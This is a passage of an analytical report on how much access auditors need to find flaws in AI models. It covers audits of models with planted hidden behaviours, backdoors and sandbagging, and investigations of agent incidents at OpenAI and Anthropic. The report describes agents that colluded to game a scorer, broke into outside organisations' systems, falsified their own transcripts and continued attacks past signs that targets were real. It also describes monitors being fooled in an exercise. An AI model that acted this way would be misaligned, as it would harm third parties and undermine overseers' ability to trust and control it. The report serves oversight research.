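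The set-ups differ, so the 12% and the 13% are not strictly comparable. Pooling tripled the success rate of agents that sometimes found the answer, but it would do very little for agents that could only chat, because their success rate was near zero.

Someone also has to check the claims in these descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the training does not reward usefulness to a human monitor, and quotes an earlier finding that nearly every description contains a claim that the surrounding text contradicts. Longer training does not reliably fix the problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that every test result improved early in training but some auditing results later got worse. They also developed changes that reduce the number of false claims.

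### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

A single hidden objective is a narrow basis for comparing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and praising the work of Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to disclose their behaviours.

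An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it listed ten suspected behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This standard is generous, but the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even when it was released.

With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three further tools let it write the first words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have the model continue raw text outside the chat format. These tools alone did not raise the success rate, which was between 34.5% and 35.0%. When a helper model wrote a large and varied set of prompts for each tool, the success rates rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

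The helper gave the agent more labour but no new access. This is the best experimental evidence that cheap analysis can get much more out of limited access. The result is especially encouraging because none of the three tools requires the weights. A regulator would still have to ask for these tools, since an ordinary chat window does not offer them, but a developer reveals far less by allowing unusual prompts than by giving access to the model's weights.

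The benefit depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behaviour. It was large for models trained on documents, where the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. The hardest models learned from example conversations and then went through the stronger of two kinds of training against disclosure. No tool, including those that used the model's internals, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models. Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which kind of model best represents future frontier systems.

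Tools that read or alter the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. They helped with some of the easier models but, on average, gave slightly worse results on models trained more strongly against disclosure. One tool, which adjusts internal activity to make the model more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The adjusted models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

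By Blackwell's ordering, extra information can't hurt an auditor, but in practice these agents had limited attention and often used their tools badly. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked up features related to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, clues like these were enough to lead the agent to the hidden behavior. When a model was biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 15 with helper-written prompts, so internal access wasn't necessary there either.

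The researchers expect more capable agents to make better use of what a tool reveals. Poor results for internal tools in early 2026 may therefore reflect the agents' limitations more than the value of access.

### Training a model to describe itself

White-box methods had caught up by April 2026. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained about 600 copies of an ordinary language model, each with a known unusual behaviour. They also trained one small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the same add-on to a new model built from the same original and ask that model what it has learned.

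With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best prompting tool, so the lead may be only one percentage point.

| Target | What the agent could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden objective | Chat or sparse autoencoders, no training data | Almost never |
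| Hidden objective | English descriptions of internal activity, no training data | 12% |
| Hidden objective | Interpretability tools and training-data search | 13% |
| Hidden objective | The same, with many runs pooled | 42% |
| AuditBench | Chat | 35.5% |
| AuditBench | Best earlier white-box tool | 44% |
| AuditBench | Raw text continuation with helper-written prompts | 58% |
| AuditBench | Introspection adapter | 59% |

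The add-on was less successful on an open replica of the model with the hidden objective. It revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 when the researchers questioned the replica without it, but it never revealed the objective itself. An investigator would still have to work that out from what the 16 behaviours have in common.

Its most impressive result came from nine models that Shenoy and colleagues trained to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, replying in the same cipher, and to behave normally otherwise. For a tester who doesn't know the cipher, this attack comes close to Srivastava's worst case, a cryptographic trigger that queries can't find. Inspecting the training data would not reveal the attack either, because the data consists of harmless examples and encrypted text. The add-on led to a correct description of the hidden behaviour at least once for seven of the nine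 models, and in 57.8% of all attempts, although the descriptions never mentioned the cipher.

### The case for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging a piece of software without reading or changing its code. They were arguing against a position companies had taken with lawmakers. Google, for example, said while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs.

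They argue in part that access to the weights helps an auditor find failures. With the weights, an auditor can calculate gradients, which show how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use them to search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. The auditor can also alter the model's internal activity directly to see what it takes to make the model misbehave. These attacks are stronger than any a user could attempt from outside, so auditors can be more confident in a model that withstands them.

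A black-box auditor cannot tell whether a behaviour, such as a refusal, comes from the model or from the filters around it. A model can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. Casper and colleagues expect interpretability tools to show more reliably what a model knows and why it gives a particular answer, which would also help developers fix faults more precisely. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors and secret loyalties, cites their argument and recommends that developers run both black-box and white-box tests at every checkpoint.

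The experiments support the claim about efficiency fairly well. In the lie-detection task, access to one hidden layer improved results more on average than thirty times as much data. The cipher result supports the claim even more strongly, because no realistic number of ordinary queries would have revealed the attack. None of these experiments tested gradient-based attacks, so they provide no evidence for or against that part of the argument.

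Experiments have given less support to the claim about explanation. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested ways to find poisoned tasks in a model's training data. A method based on word probabilities and sample replies did as well as one with full access to the model's internal states. The internal signals ranked every poisoned task in the top three only when the auditor also had clean models for comparison, which a real auditor may not have. In a 2026 Anthropic test, AI agents had to judge whether a particular change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with interpretability tools did no better than an agent that saw only the transcript.

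*How to train your model organism* (2026) helps explain the mixed record. Its experiments planted biases in models that handle clinical cases. White-box tools improved audits for racial bias, but steering a model's internal activity made audits for age bias worse. Black-box audits did better when models mentioned their bias more often in their outputs (a correlation of 0.79). Internal access should therefore help most when a model's outputs reveal little about its flaws. In many of the experiments where it added nothing, anyone could see the flaws in the outputs by asking the right questions.

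The weakest part of the case is the hope that access will let auditors clear a model. In an auditing game at AISI, one team trained models to underperform on purpose, or sandbag, and another tried to detect it. Shenoy and colleagues report that ten methods failed to find the sandbagging models reliably, including some that used the models' internals or trained them further. When the introspection add-on was later applied, these models described sandbagging in 33% of replies, compared with 15.8% for similar models that were not sandbagging. That difference is enough to help an auditor decide where to look more closely, but far too weak to clear a model.

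Audits do much better when a model doesn't try to hide its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a human auditor working with an AI agent on five models. Three were trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and two were harmless. The auditor identified all three saboteurs and raised no false alarms.

The most promising white-box tools are hard for a regulator to build. To make an introspection adapter for a company's model, an auditor would have to train hundreds of copies of the model. That would take computing power, skilled staff, and either the weights or very broad access to a training service. Once built, the adapter can quickly check many later versions of the same model. A regulator with the right to inspect a model but no staff able to do this work would probably learn more from chat access and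 a good prompt-writing agent.

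## Case studies: investigators working with company records

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an AI agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string of characters as proof. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on an improvised board, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the strings, and about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

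OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert came on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later. OpenAI had held the relevant records all along, but its monitoring had not warned the researchers running the test.

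### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood agreed with the company on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's suggestion, whether the benchmark had encouraged the misconduct.

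The researchers worked mainly with agent transcripts and a copy of the message board. Each transcript recorded what a single agent did and the reasoning it wrote down along the way. The message board copy had 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers also interviewed nine OpenAI staff in some depth. They had planned to spend two days at the company's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

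| | 29–31 July | 5–6 August | 15–16 August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts | About 80, later 285 | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| Message board | Partial copy, full copy late on the last day | Full copy | Full copy |
| Share of relevant agent activity in the transcripts | Not known at the time | Roughly 30% | A bit over 90% |
| Limit on AI analysis, in tokens (word pieces) per minute | 40 million | 180 million | 400 million |

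On the second visit the researchers had almost no new records, but they had more time and over four times the capacity for AI analysis. This let them decode many of the files on the board, sort the messages into basic categories and better understand how the agents reasoned about ethics. They were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been.

The third visit brought more than four times as many transcripts, and the researchers could now match most messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They pieced together how large joint projects had developed and which agents had handed out the work. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was the name of an agent and not, as they had thought, a stage of some project. The name usually referred to an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

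Access probably explains most of this progress, but the limit on AI analysis more than doubled at the same time. One of the third visit's main discoveries, that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, may have resulted more from labour than from access. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. If the earlier 285 transcripts were typical, they included about 20 such cases, which an earlier search for deception missed and a better search might have found.

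The researchers knew how much was missing only because they could check the transcripts against the message board. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could trace three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. On the third visit, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. Without the message board, they could easily have assumed that the 285 transcripts covered most of what happened. OpenAI had picked those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It chose the later ones by a simple rule that the researchers could inspect.

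### What OpenAI kept closed

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators could read what the agents had written but could not rerun them under different conditions.

OpenAI also limited the period under investigation. This excluded its agents' use of improvised message boards during training since May and their later compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The causes of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of safeguards and the company's planned fixes were also out of scope. The Decoder reports that METR had proposed broader investigations for such cases, which would include tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's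 remedies would deal with the cause. A full investigation like this could take weeks or months.

The investigators also could not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. Within two weeks of their report, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also used a German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. According to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI had filed an incident report with the European Commission but confirmed this use publicly only after Reuters had reported it. No further analysis of the July transcripts would have shown with much confidence whether there had been other incidents.

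OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a broad description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues say they noted every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. These redactions would not affect a regulator with the right to see the private version, but the limits on scope would affect it as much as any other reader.

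### A thousand pages of AI analysis

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at two million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read all 1,300. The investigators gave most of this work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The analysis would have cost about $400,000 at normal prices, or roughly $300 per transcript, but OpenAI provided free credits. The investigators say a similar study would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

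Cheap AI labour even made up for some missing information. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, and OpenAI said it could not recover this information with the time and computing power available. The AI agents instead estimated the times from moments when an agent under investigation had happened to see the current time. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. As a further check, OpenAI then supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

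The AI analysts often did poor work. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not realise for some time. Another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The analysts also tended to take the side of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and had given the change a harmless-sounding label. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

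This was more worrying because the model used for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. A regulator could repeat important parts of such an analysis with a model from a different developer. An open model would be especially convenient because it could run on the company's own servers, so no records would have to leave the company.

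The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, too much for three people to check in six days. They ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour. The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the results from three of these searches, including those for large joint projects and for team structures. By then the main limit was human attention, and another $400,000 of credits would probably have helped less than another week with the same records or a few more experienced people.

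### Records that agents can change

The investigators found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had deliberately falsified part of the record, which is a problem for any regulator that plans to rely on logs. All of these cases were small tests and easy to recognise. The investigators also looked for subtler falsification and found none, but it would be harder to detect, and their search had missed at least one known case.

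Other parts of the record were missing. Some transcripts ended too early, and others had gaps because an agent's working environment had been reset. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control over its systems to make deletions possible. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the copy materially, but they could not rule it out.

The value of raw logs therefore depends on whether someone can check them against a record that the agents could not reach, such as the logs of the organisation they attacked. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts support this. Regulators usually think of access as what the developer is willing to hand over, but with agents like these they will also have to ask who else could have edited the records.

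### Doubts about independence

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, objected to the investigation's limited scope. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups such as METR need companies to let them in again, so they have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing access. This problem would remain even with generous terms.

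Wijk and colleagues largely concede Krueger's point. They write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims, and METR took no payment apart from the free credits. They also praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and providing more data when asked.

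The plane-crash comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI eventually handed over nearly all the relevant transcripts for the agreed period. OpenAI also says it encrypted the main model, so a body with the power to demand access could probably still examine it. The criticism of the scope is harder to answer, because OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions before the investigators had seen the evidence. Pressure to stay on good terms with OpenAI probably did not change the count of 1,200 agents, but it could easily have affected how the report described the company's conduct, and readers cannot tell where it did.

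### Anthropic's unread logs

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation during a cybersecurity test. The tests were meant to run without an internet connection, but an evaluation partner's environment was connected by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, says the review covered 141,006 test runs and the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

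The review had missed a fourth incident, from January. The AI agents Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while collecting material for METR, which was preparing to investigate the incidents. Anthropic disclosed the January case in September, after widening the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

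This is the clearest case in which access was not the constraint. Anthropic had every transcript but had not looked at them closely enough. Once it had a reason to search, it found three incidents in about a day. A regulator could not have done the same because it did not have the transcripts. With both the transcripts and the analysts, it might have found the January incident in the winter. METR's involvement helped even before its investigation began, because Anthropic found the fourth case while preparing to share its records.

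Anthropic also changed its mind about what the incidents meant. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because Claude had mostly written that it believed it was in a simulation. Its researchers then reran Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, from different points in the original transcript, after editing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing, and that the company should not have based such strong claims in July on what the model had written.

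A second model had stopped by itself after it identified its target as real, which Anthropic took in July as a reason for cautious optimism. When the researchers reran that model, it continued the attack in most runs. The original transcript was accurate but showed only one of several things the model might have done. At OpenAI, the investigators could not check whether they were making the same mistake, because they could not run the main model.

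### Four companies before the incidents

In its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. All four companies let METR use their most capable internal models and told it how they used AI agents in their own work, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026). METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active company investigation, or keep it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

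Some of this evidence could only have come from the companies. They gave METR information about the design of their models, which showed that the most capable ones could not reason at length without writing the reasoning down. A monitor that reads the written reasoning therefore has a good chance of catching a complicated plan. Outsiders can test how well a model does without written reasoning, as METR also did, but a poor score might only mean that they prompted the model in the wrong way. Companies also told METR privately about incidents involving their agents.

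Besides answering questions, Anthropic let a METR researcher work inside the company for several weeks and play the part of a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they would cover a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. A questionnaire would probably not have revealed either finding, since Anthropic may not have known them.

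METR still had to take some things on trust, such as the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. Its conclusion about large rogue deployments also assumed that the company was actively investigating. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days while nobody at OpenAI was looking for them.

### The missing comparison

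METR's later work at Anthropic is close to a test of how much access matters, because the depth of access varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal risk report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted none of it. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers also had extensive non-public data. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought its models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

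The deeper access may not explain this disagreement, because the two reviews covered different risks and METR might have reached the same view from the risk report alone. More access also left some questions unresolved. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot reassess it.

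Unlike in the experiments with planted flaws, nobody knows what the investigators at OpenAI missed, or what a second team with less access and more time would have found. The other cases have the same weakness. The cases are also unusual because they come from companies that let outsiders in or published their own failures. A company that did neither could have had worse incidents and would not appear here.

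A better comparison would not take many resources. When OpenAI provided the larger set of transcripts in August, one investigator could have kept working on the earlier 285 for two days while the other two worked on the new ones, all with the same higher limit on AI analysis. The differences between their drafts would have roughly indicated how much the new records added.

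## Public evidence: what outsiders learn without a developer's cooperation

Hugging Face had no access to OpenAI's records, but it noticed the July intruders and cut them off before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Outsiders often have evidence that doesn't depend on a developer's cooperation. They can test any model the public can use, study satellite images of data centres, and read papers, permits and job advertisements. AI makes this work much cheaper, and a developer can do little to stop it.

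### Testing released models

One of the best-known outside measures of AI ability is METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, METR runs each model about eight times on every task in three collections, most of them about software or AI research, and compares its success with the time people need for the same tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 of these tasks, which comes to about 47,000 attempts at eight runs each. Computers can run these attempts with little supervision, but the human times are expensive to collect and cause much of the error.

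METR's analysis treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact, even if only a few people tried. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous forum writer, checked how much this matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), using code written almost entirely by AI. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, a reported horizon of 40 hours might really be 17 hours or 92 hours.

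These tests are therefore a good guide to how fast models are improving, but a poor basis for a rule that applies to models above a fixed time horizon. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong as well. Checking this requires data that METR holds.

Equal steps on the scale can also differ in difficulty. Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

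The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI reports a score of 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro the following March. GPT-5.3 Codex, released a month before GPT-5.4 Pro, has a range of 153.7 to 159.7. That range includes the central scores of both the model before it and the one after. The index clearly shows progress over seven months, but it can't reliably rank two consecutive models.

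Outsiders have more trouble testing how a model behaves than what it can do. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test can behave well until the test ends. It usually can't fake success on a hard programming task, though it could fail on purpose.

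When METR tested GPT-5 before release, it needed OpenAI's help to check whether the model was strategically underperforming. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI review of the model's reasoning suggested that this was unlikely, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. An outsider testing a finished product has no such answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports, from METR's work on public models, that even ability tests are becoming harder to carry out well.

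### Computing power and public text

Training a frontier model takes large data centers, which are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates computing power from satellite images, permits and chip sales. Images can show how much cooling equipment a site has, permits can show its power supply, and sales figures give an upper bound on how many chips a company could have bought.

If a permit shows that a data centre can draw 140 megawatts, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking, the site can run about 100,000 chips. If each chip can do 10^15 calculations per second, and a training run uses them all at 40% of that speed for 90 days, the run takes about 3 × 10^26 calculations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so an estimate like this could show a regulator which companies to ask about.

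The power per chip, the 40% and the 90 days are all guesses. If each could be off by a factor of 1.5, the total could be off by a factor of 3.4 at worst, or about 2 if the errors are independent. AI analysts could check hundreds of sites every week and notice new construction early. They still couldn't tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, because a data centre looks the same from above either way.

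AI systems can also turn public text into datasets. Because most documents are irrelevant, even a small error rate can make most of the hits wrong. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether developers are hiring people to automate their own research. An AI system reads 10,000 job advertisements, of which 200 are relevant, and correctly classifies 95% of both the relevant and the irrelevant ones. It finds 190 of the relevant advertisements but also flags 490 others, so 72% of its hits are wrong. A second check with the same accuracy, if its mistakes are independent, leaves about 180 correct hits and 25 wrong ones. AI labour is cheap enough to make the second check affordable. However, two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a person still needs to read a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected advertisements.

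An informed outsider can learn something useful from even a single published number. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July, Kwa (2026) used this figure in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* to argue that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have made individual researchers there more than twice as productive.

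A month later, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a confidential version, which METR read, was less certain, putting the most likely figure slightly under two but calling a higher one plausible. Kwa's estimate concerns individual researchers and Anthropic's concerns its research as a whole, so both could be right. But anyone who had followed Kwa's argument would have had good reason to suspect that Anthropic's speedup was close to a factor of two.

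### Seven times faster

The best recent example of what analysis can add to a published figure comes from OpenAI's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The loss is the average, over all tokens (word pieces), of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 50% the first time and 25% the second, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

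On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own record of its models' loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. OpenAI had measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the models' training.

Two days later, METR published its analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR plotted loss against release date for 13 models since GPT-3.5, leaving out one internal model that also appears on OpenAI's chart, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend. The fitted bend fell in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before it and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability the models gave to the right piece of text grew by about 2% a year before the bend and about 17%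 a year after it.

OpenAI's chart already showed that the loss was falling. METR's analysis dated the change and measured its size, so that other people could compare it with other measures and argue about its cause. Anyone with the 13 numbers and a spreadsheet could repeat the fit in an afternoon, so analysts had been held back by a lack of data rather than a shortage of labour.

The figure of seven is fragile. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's own range as four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The range is wide partly because the earlier slope is close to zero. With the later slope fixed at 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 would give a ratio of four, and one of 0.016 would give almost ten. The steep part of the trend also covers only about nine months.

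Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. If the new pieces are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some early progress and make the later acceleration look larger. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out text is small.

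Outsiders can't settle these doubts because they have neither OpenAI's code sample nor the models as they were right after pretraining. Deliberate manipulation would be even harder to detect. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have an infinite loss. They expect subtler tricks if loss becomes the basis of a limit on AI development, as Pachocki proposes. To catch them, auditors would need to read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

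With open models, outsiders can do the whole measurement themselves. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used them to test Pachocki's proposal. Among models with equally good pretraining, ECI scores still rose over time, 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). This suggests a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to closed models, and nobody can check without their losses.

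OpenAI had previously kept its figures private, and Pachocki writes that publishing them "took some consideration" because they give competitors a clearer picture of the company. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own, and Kaplan (2026) did so on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, remarking that AI companies rarely share this kind of data. This looks a little like unravelling, since OpenAI's disclosure had made Anthropic's silence more noticeable. Two disclosures in two weeks are encouraging, but either company could stop publishing whenever its next figure is embarrassing or commercially sensitive.

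### What a trend does not explain

A sevenfold change in the loss does not mean AI progress is seven times faster. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Neither ECI nor METR's capability index shows a bend in early 2026. METR researchers have suggested that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, and that this skill can raise test scores even if the loss barely changes.

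The cause of the bend is just as uncertain. AI could be speeding up its own development, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation based on public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied its accumulated ideas and then quickly used computing power it already had. The explanation fits the dates well, although gw does not claim it is definitely true.

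Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates, which could help separate the effect of scale from that of better methods. If the loss fell about as much as the extra computing power would predict, OpenAI was mostly catching up on scale. If it fell further, the methods had improved as well. The chart would not show whether people or AI systems had found the better methods. An investigator would need the company's research records to determine that.

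A similar dispute about Anthropic shows more directly what inside access adds. The blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's November report on Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), pointing out that the company's public ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025 and that this is visible without internal data. OpenAI's scores had done the same in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

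METR had spent 11 weeks on that report, with Anthropic's cooperation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, as the public scores also show. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, so even with the additional access it could not estimate the size of the effect very precisely.

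METR learned more about the cause through its access. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. That is consistent with nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration began. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to test the 80% figure. METR quotes the company as saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

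Outsiders find it hard to tell what caused a change in a model's performance because developers change many things between releases. Researchers inside the company can train two versions of a model that differ in one respect and compare them. Outsiders get a new model every few months, and its data, training method and amount of computing power may all be different. Epoch AI had this problem when it studied the arrival of reasoning models. Three of its four measures showed progress speeding up, but within a few months companies had increased reinforcement learning, used more computing power on each answer and taught models to reason in writing, which made it hard to separate the effects of each change.

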